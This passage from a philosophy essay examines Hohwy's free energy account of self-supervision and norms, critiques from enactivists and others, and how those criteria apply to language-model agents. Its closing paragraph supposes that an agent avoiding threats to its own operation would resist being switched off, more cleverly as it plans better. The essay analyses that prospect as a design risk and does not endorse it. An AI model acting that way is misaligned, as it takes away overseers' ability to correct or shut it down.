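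Hohwy claims only that conforming to the principle is sufficient for self-supervision. He allows that other principles might also ensure it, although he knows of none developed in as much depth. The argument still depends on the four steps, because a theorist gains nothing by adopting a principle whose solution fails.

### What the hypotheses are about

The second step assumes a generative model already exists, since free energy is defined in terms of one. Hohwy says the system comes to know its model by inverting it, or working back from inputs to causes. But a system can only invert a model it has. In a footnote he sets aside the difference between updating beliefs under a model and choosing between models, although his original dilemma was about where the model comes from.

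This matters because the formula for free energy contains the probabilities of the hypotheses but nothing about what they stand for. The following argument is again not from the published debate. Suppose a system has two hypotheses, which we have been calling "dog" and "sheep". If we reinterpret the first as "dog, or sheep at dusk" and the second as "sheep, except at dusk", without changing any probabilities, the free energy is the same for every input and the same q minimises it. So we can't tell from the minimisation of free energy which interpretation is correct, any more than we could from the wiring.

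Several philosophers have raised related worries about predictive theories of the brain. In *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, Wiese distinguishes the mathematical contents of the brain's representations from their cognitive contents, which are what the representations are about in the ordinary sense. He thinks one can specify the mathematical contents in a fairly general way, and asks what constraints the theory places on the cognitive contents. In *Moderate Predictive Processing*, Krzysztof Dołęga finds the constraints too weak to settle disputes about what generative models represent, and urges moderation. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, list the usual requirements on a theory of content. It should fit scientific practice, allow for error, assign determinate contents and avoid assuming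 the content it sets out to explain. Hohwy's four steps address error directly, but they don't secure determinate contents.

Kiefer and Hohwy offer a way to fill the gap. They argue that a model represents the world by sharing its causal structure, and that each hypothesis gets its content from its place in the whole network. The "dog" hypothesis, for example, predicts barking, and the barking is likely to move around when the owner takes the dog for a walk. This makes it much harder to reinterpret "dog", because another category would have to fit all of these connections. "Sheep" wouldn't fit, because sheep don't bark. However, this account relies on the claim that content comes from a resemblance between model and world that the system exploits, which is not part of the four steps from existence to norms.

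### Accuracy about the world

A system can weigh its evidence perfectly and still be wrong. Hohwy thinks that exact Bayesian inference is likely to lead to truth, but he leaves the question open, since for his purposes it is enough that the system can violate a norm. Kiefer and Hohwy had gone further and proposed two measures of misrepresentation:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Internal: KL( q(h) ‖ p(h \| s) ) | The system's current beliefs and the exact posterior under its own model |
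| External: KL( p(h \| s) ‖ c(h) ) | That posterior and the actual probabilities of the causes |

Internal misrepresentation can be zero even when external misrepresentation is not. In the earlier field example, the animal ended with the exact posterior of 0.31 for a dog, so its internal misrepresentation was zero. But suppose that only one in ten animals there is a dog, rather than the eight in ten given by its prior. The correct probability is then 0.01, and the external misrepresentation is 0.75 nats.

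Kiefer and Hohwy accept that the internal measure shows only whether beliefs agree with the model. They argue that it will very probably track the external measure over time, because sensory input from the world keeps correcting the model. An animal that kept seeing sheep in the field where it expected dogs would lower its prior for dogs.

This works for a bad prior, but it is less convincing for a bad set of categories. Kiefer and Hohwy grant that two different networks of causes could in principle produce the same distribution of sensory inputs, but say the chance of this in real cases is negligible. One objection, also unpublished, is that it is certain in some standard statistical models. Suppose that two independent causes, each with the same normal distribution, add together in fixed proportions to produce the inputs. A model that rotates the pair, replacing each cause with a mixture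 of the two, can predict exactly the same inputs, so no amount of further observation would reveal which pair is real. Most natural scenes are less symmetrical than this, and an agent that moves things around can rule out some alternatives that a passive observer can't. But how much this helps depends on the environment and what the agent can do in it, so existence alone doesn't guarantee that the internal measure tracks the truth.

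### Whether "dog or sheep" is ruled out

Kiefer and Hohwy also address the disjunction problem. They argue that a system with a single "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis has an underfitted model, one too simple for the world it describes, and will predict its input less well in the long run.

For example, suppose that dogs in a district weigh 20 kg on average and sheep 70 kg, each with a standard deviation of 5 kg, and that the two are equally common. A system that uses a single bell-shaped distribution for both does best by centring it on 45 kg, with a standard deviation of about 25 kg. It treats 45 kg as the most likely weight, although almost no animal weighs that. A system with separate hypotheses for dogs and sheep has an average surprise about 0.9 nats lower per animal.

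So the argument explains why a system would do better with two concepts than with one, at least if it has to predict weights. It doesn't explain why a system that uses a single concept for both animals is making a mistake about sheep rather than correctly applying a broad category. Kiefer and Hohwy respond by denying that ignorance and misrepresentation are deeply different. On their view, the broad category is somewhat inaccurate because it represents the world as simpler than it is. This oddly implies that a toddler who calls every four-legged creature an animal is slightly wrong about each of them.

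In footnote 21 of the 2020 paper, Hohwy considers whether his account should exclude such concepts, since "dog or sheep" is a perfectly good concept with its own conditions for being right or wrong. He says the free energy principle could allow it if having it might help to minimise free energy. If it wouldn't help, and the concept is legitimate anyway, the principle would be "only a partial solution".

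It also looks partial when the alternatives differ only in cases the system never meets. "Dog, or sheep on the moon" makes the same predictions as "dog" for every animal on Earth. Neither concept fits the input better, so the underfitting argument doesn't apply. Kripke's sceptic relied on this kind of case. A Bayesian can give the stranger concept a lower prior, but then the prior needs a justification.

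This weakens the pragmatic argument but does not refute it. A theorist who adopts the principle gets a standard for how a system should weigh evidence, given its hypotheses. The standard is useful because it requires no teacher, but a theory of self-supervision also has to explain why the hypotheses are about one thing rather than another.

### Norms for the system itself

Williams had argued that the free energy principle is necessarily true only as a description of systems behaving *as if* they minimise free energy. If so, it is unclear why the description should set standards for the systems themselves.

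Consider a bead on a rod, attached by elastic to pegs at 10 and 16 metres. Each piece of elastic pulls in proportion to its length, and their stiffnesses are 0.25 and 1. The bead's potential energy has the same formula as free energy in the earlier example of an animal judging the distance of a fence, and the bead comes to rest at 14.8 metres, exactly the animal's best estimate. While it bounces, its potential energy goes up and down but falls on average. Nobody would say that the bead *should* be at 14.8 metres, or that it was mistaken on the way there. (This comparison, too, is not from the published debate.)

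Hohwy can reply that the bead does nothing to maintain itself and, like other mere mechanisms, doesn't infer its own courses of action. This distinction is reasonable, but it means approximating Bayes' rule isn't enough for normativity, since one can describe the bead as doing that. The norms must come from self-maintenance or from the ability to choose between courses of action.

Friston and his colleagues are less concerned about the "as if". Friston says that the mathematical equivalence allows a teleological reading of the brain, in terms of purposes. Friston and colleagues likewise say that, on a teleological reading, the principle gives a normative account of self-organisation. But being allowed to read a system this way doesn't make the purposes the system's own. Ramstead and colleagues try to keep the standards the organism's own through what they call organism-centred fictionalism.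 Fictionalists treat representations as useful fictions in scientists' descriptions, but this version ties their content to the organism's own internal states. Hohwy needs something stronger, because a mistake by the system's own standards has to be a mistake whether or not anyone finds it useful to call it one.

Another published objection concerns what the norms recommend. For belief, Bayes' rule is a plausible standard, though Hohwy says he isn't defending it. For action, the standard is to bring about the states one's model makes probable. Colombo (2020), in *Maladaptive social norms, cultural progress, and the free-energy principle*, objects that this equates the value of an outcome with its probability. He was responding to an account of culture based on the principle, and argued that the equation would make complying with any social norm adaptive, when many social norms are harmful.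 The same difficulty arises for individuals. Someone who has smoked every day for thirty years is very likely to be found smoking. Hohwy could answer, as he did about the dark room, that the long run is what matters, and that the smoker also expects to go on breathing. But then whether smoking meets the norm again depends on which expectations count, which the derivation from existence doesn't specify.

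## Goals and the design of agents, 2020 to 2026

A creature that only avoids surprise seems to have no reason to want anything. Critics usually illustrate this with the dark room problem. A dark, silent room is easy to predict, so the creature seems to have no reason to leave. Hohwy had answered that it would soon get hungry. The philosopher Colin Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), objects that hunger is predictable too. Lying there with his eyes shut, he could predict that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." Being able to predict hunger is not the same as being moved by it. Klein allows that the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world.

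Friston's bolder answer was that people do not expect to be in dark rooms and so find it surprising to be in one. The psychologists Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), accept that this would get the agent out of the room, but they worry that it leaves the theory without content. They compare it with B. F. Skinner's claim that reinforcement explains all behaviour. Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them. Skinner said they find it self-reinforcing, and Chomsky replied that this was either false or true of anything people might do. If people give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds, a theorist can supply a similar prediction for every other action.

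Sun and Firestone also take up Klein's puzzle about thirst. On the predictive theory, a thirsty woman predicts that she is drinking and reaches for a glass to make the prediction true. But she could remove the same prediction error by dropping the prediction, which is often easier than finding water. People on a hunger strike or a religious fast do seem to revise what they predict about eating and drinking, which counts against the possible reply that some predictions are impossible to drop. Wiese raised much the same question in 2014, when he asked what makes one brain state a belief and another a goal.

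### Choosing a coat

Hohwy replies to Klein in a long footnote to the 2020 paper, with the example of an agent that must avoid getting too cold. The agent chooses between policies, which are sequences of actions such as fetching a coat and putting it on. Since its preferences are prior expectations, it picks the policy whose likely results come closest to those expectations.

Active inference does this by ranking policies on their expected free energy, where a lower score is better. One way to write it is as risk plus ambiguity:

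G(π) = KL( q(o | π) ‖ p(o) ) + E[ H( p(o | h) ) ]

Here q(o | π) is the agent's forecast of the outcomes o under policy π, and p(o) is its preferred distribution over outcomes. Risk is the divergence between the two. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about outcomes that would remain if the agent knew the hidden causes h. It is high, for example, for a policy that leads the agent into fog, where it can't see clearly.

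Hohwy gives no numbers, so suppose the agent expects to be warm with probability 0.9. It forecasts warmth with probability 0.2 if it stays as it is and 0.8 if it puts on a coat. Ambiguity is the same either way. The risk of staying as it is comes to 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or 1.36 nats. The last column of the table gives the result for a second agent that expects to be warm with probability 0.1.

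| Policy | Forecast of warmth | Risk if p(warm) = 0.9 | Risk if p(warm) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.2 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| Put on a coat | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Two agents can follow the free energy principle perfectly, yet one puts on a coat and the other leaves it on the hook. The principle specifies how an agent chooses, but which action it chooses depends on its model. Hohwy likewise writes that a system can rank policies only given an internal model.

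The calculation answers the puzzle about thirst, at least formally. The agent can revise its forecast as often as the evidence requires and still act, because it compares each forecast with p(o), which it holds fixed while it chooses. The calculation also helps with a case that Sun and Firestone raise in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, their second 2020 letter. Someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much. If predictions work by making themselves come true, this one should make her drink too much, yet she asks her friends to keep an eye on her. In the formula, her prediction is the forecast q(o | π) for an evening without help, and asking her friends is a different policy with a better forecast.

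But this answer relies on two sets of probabilities with different functions. An agent shivering with no coat in reach forecasts warmth with probability 0.2 but still "expects" it with probability 0.9. The 0.9 is called an expectation but works like a desire. Supporters of the predictive theory had hoped to replace beliefs and desires with a single kind of state, but Sun and Firestone object that these supporters have reintroduced desires under another name. The coat example supports this objection.

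### Optimism and curiosity

Two groups of Hohwy's allies replied to Sun and Firestone in 2020, and both tried to explain where preferences come from. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark say that agents make optimistic predictions and hold them with high precision. Some, such as the prediction of adequate blood sugar, are present from birth. Others gain precision through habit or are learned from parents and friends. A hunger striker temporarily gives political expectations more precision than bodily ones. Goals can also turn into beliefs. For example, a child who thinks of herself as a maths whiz, and then does badly, may lower her opinion of her ability.

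Sun and Firestone answer that whether a prediction is optimistic depends on what the agent wants, which may be a feast with friends or, for an ascetic, a day of meditation alone. They also imagine a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that keep every bodily variable where it should be, and doubt that anyone would stay even then. Van de Cruys and colleagues can reply that people also have optimistic predictions about friends and hikes. The sources they list for such predictions, namely birth, habit and upbringing, are sensible, but a psychologist who believes in ordinary desires could accept them all. The predictive theory adds an account of how an agent weighs such goals against each other and against the evidence.

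Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, rely on curiosity instead. One can rearrange expected free energy to include a term that lowers it as the information expected from a policy increases. An agent that looks far enough ahead will therefore explore, even if exploring temporarily raises its prediction error. They stress that this term follows from the mathematics and did not have to be added separately.

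A made-up example shows how much this achieves. An agent in a dark room thinks a bush outside is equally likely to have berries or not. If it stays in, it will see darkness. If it goes out, it will see either berries or bare branches, and so learn which it is. Suppose its preferences give all three sights the same probability, one third. Staying then scores 1.10 nats and going out scores 0.41. The agent chooses the lower score, so it goes out. The difference of 0.69 nats is the value of finding out about the bush. Now suppose its preferences give darkness a probability of 0.8 and each of the other sights 0.1. Staying scores 0.22 and going out scores 1.61, so the agent stays. In this example, curiosity gets the agent out only if its preferences give darkness a probability below one half.

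Curiosity also stops motivating the agent once it knows about the bush. Going out again would teach it nothing, so only its preferences can give it a reason to return. Sun and Firestone make a similar point about people who replay a favourite song, or who learn that they are dying and finally take the trip they always wanted. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They think the framework is useful because it produces testable models of simpler things, such as where people move their eyes.

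### Pebbles, pendulums and purposes

Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the way living things maintain themselves, have a more basic objection. They argue that if the principle describes both a bird and a pebble, which keeps to a small set of states for centuries, it can't explain why only the bird has purposes. The philosopher Kathryn Nave develops the enactivist case in her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025), which Hohwy recommends to his readers as a detailed counterpart to his own.

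The breadth of the principle isn't in dispute. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), who want to combine it with enactivism, accept in *The Problem of Meaning* that it covers pebbles, Watt governors and pendulums. Two pendulums hung from the same beam affect each other's swing through it until they swing in time, and each can be described as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and his colleagues call this "mere" active inference, and say that it is only a description. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that select actions by their expected free energy, and so can change their own relation to their surroundings.

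Hohwy makes nearly the same distinction in the 2020 paper, between systems that infer their own policies and mere mechanisms. In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) set a stricter requirement for cognition. They argue that responding flexibly to the environment, as bacteria do, is not enough. A cognitive agent must also be able to detach itself from the present and work out what would happen if it acted differently. They add in a footnote that even if a system can be described as minimising free energy, it may not be carrying out any such computation.

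This does separate the bird from the pebble, but by a feature that existence doesn't guarantee, since the pebble exists too. Hohwy's argument from existence to norms was supposed to need no facts about particular mechanisms, and whether something compares possible futures is such a fact. Hohwy can say that he meant the argument only for self-organising systems, which have to act to persist. But bacteria do that too, and on the stricter criterion it doesn't make them cognitive. So the explanation of purpose depends on what kind of model a system has, which biologists have to find out case by case.

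Enactivists also doubt that the mathematics suits living things. As Kiverstein and colleagues report, Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued in 2022 that organisms have histories full of unpredictable changes to new forms of order, such as the growth of an embryo or metamorphosis. A system that returns to a steady state keeps no trace of how it got there. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues argued that the mathematics holds only for systems whose exchanges with the environment are symmetrical, whereas an agent regulates the exchange and its environment doesn't. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems revisit their usual states on average without settling into any of them, and that these systems can retain their history. They think active inference could model this, but knew of nobody who had built the models.

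The International Society for the Philosophy of the Sciences of the Mind (ISPSM) announced an online symposium for 12 May 2026 on Hohwy's and Nave's books. Its organisers described the two accounts as opposites, and the topics they listed included whether the norms that govern our grip on the world are biological or epistemic. For an enactivist, a bacterium that swims towards poison does badly because the poison threatens a body that has to keep rebuilding itself, whereas Hohwy's norm concerns how a system weighs its evidence.

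### Value in The Self-Evidencing Agent

Hohwy's 2026 book extends this account to whole human lives. In the introduction, he says that the fundamental outcome of action is reduced uncertainty, and that usefulness and curiosity both emerge from this. On this account, rationality is "inference to the best decision", a kind of trial and error constrained by the agent's model. The measure of success is simple, so most of the effort goes into maintaining the model, and people with different models can reasonably decide differently.

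People can also change what they prefer. For Hohwy, the self is the part of the agent's model that represents causes within the agent. By acting, a person can produce evidence for one version of that self rather than another. For instance, someone who starts running every morning collects evidence that she is a runner, and may come to expect it of herself. This account is more attractive than a fixed list of built-in drives and partly explains the ascetic, but it leaves open which selves are worth becoming.

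Hohwy asks whether an account so focused on the self makes agents inherently egotistical, and argues that value and ethics "cannot arise inherently from self-evidencing". He still sees a place for them, and emphasises democratic discourse. The coat example leads to the same conclusion on a small scale. An agent that expects to dominate its neighbours, and chooses its policies accordingly, can forecast very well and have low expected free energy. If something is wrong with such an agent, the reason has to come from outside the theory.

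### Whose standards does a machine have?

Hohwy discusses machines mainly in the footnotes of the 2020 paper, but he gives fairly definite criteria there. A supervised learner gets its standards of right and wrong from whoever labelled its examples. Hohwy grants that engineers can make valuable progress this way, but he thinks machine learning will help explain human intelligence only if it starts from self-supervision, because people have only sensory input and prior belief to work with.

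Machine-learning researchers use "self-supervised" more narrowly, for training a system to predict a hidden part of the data from the rest. Hohwy says that this is still supervised in a sense, since the data provide the supervision, and that the disjunction problem arises here too, for instance when a system that has learned from pictures of dogs predicts an ear to the upper right of a nose. He doesn't claim that all such methods fail. Some may conform to the free energy principle without being designed to, and others may have norms for a different reason.

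Hohwy judges action by the same criterion that he used to exclude the Watt governor. If a designer fixes a machine's repertoire, the designer has done the inference for it. This criterion doesn't rule out machines that run active inference themselves but don't obviously organise or maintain themselves, and Hohwy leaves open whether they have norms of their own. They might only emulate a self-supervised system, or some might be truly normative, in which case he would count them as self-organising.

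Kiverstein and colleagues want artificial agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals. They say such an agent must consist of processes that keep one another going and would otherwise break down, and it must avoid situations that threaten this. Since a robot with a metabolism is very hard to build, they suggest giving robots habits, which also sustain themselves and fade without practice. One of their examples is the morning cigarette, a habit that persists although it may harm the body. A robot whose norms came from its habits could therefore meet its own standards while wearing itself out.

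They also point out that most active inference models choose from a list of policies that the modeller wrote in advance. By Hohwy's criterion, much of the inference in those models belongs to the modeller. Kiverstein and colleagues hope that an agent's habits would narrow its options without such a list.

### A language-model agent by Hohwy's criteria

Neither the 2020 paper nor the introduction to the 2026 book discusses language models, so applying Hohwy's criteria to them is an inference, not his stated view. Developers typically train an agent built on a language model in stages, and in the first stage the model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its score is the surprise, in the technical sense, of the fragment that actually came next. But the developers choose the texts, and the model can't do anything to get different ones. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues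 (2024) call the models that generative AI learns in this way passive, and contrast them with those of organisms, which have to control the sensory consequences of their actions.

Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers, which are labels in Hohwy's sense. After that they let it attempt tasks and reward it for success, so it acts and observes the results. *Predictive Minds* (2023) had identified the lack of a tight loop between acting and perceiving as the main difference between language models and active inference agents, and suggested that the loop might soon close. It has largely closed in agents that run a program, read the error message and try again. Such an agent can also write programs that nobody listed beforehand, so its repertoire is much less fixed than the Watt governor's. Its standard of success still comes from the people who designed the rewards,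 and other people keep its hardware running. By Hohwy's criteria, it seems to infer its own policies in pursuit of preferences it was given.

Some researchers want to use active inference to end agents' dependence on human-designed rewards. In *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) argues that training on these rewards requires an ever larger workforce, and that active inference would let agents learn from experience without it. But an active inference agent still needs a distribution p(o) that describes which observations it prefers, and ln p(o) has the same role in the formula for expected free energy as a reward. If an engineer sets p(o) to 0.9 for warmth, that preference comes from the engineer, just as a reward would. The agent has its own preferences only if it learns p(o) itself.

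Suppose an agent learns its preferences by counting. It starts with the equivalent of nine warm days and one cold one, so it expects warmth with probability 0.9. It then spends eighty cold days without a coat. Its count is now nine warm days out of ninety, so its expectation of warmth falls to 0.1, and when someone offers it a coat, it refuses. It has learned the goal of being cold from its own experience, without a supervisor. A designer could prevent this by fixing the preference for warmth, but the designer would then be supplying the standard again.

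An agent that infers its own goals may therefore infer bad ones, and designers who want good goals need a source for them other than the free energy principle. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes agents that hold their beliefs in ordinary language, so that people can read and oversee them, and that work under explicit preferences and safety constraints. These features might well make an agent safer, but they are additions to active inference, which would work just as well with other preferences.

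Meeting the enactivists' conditions could make matters worse, because an agent that avoids threats to its continued operation has a reason to avoid being switched off. The better it plans, the more ways it will find to do so.
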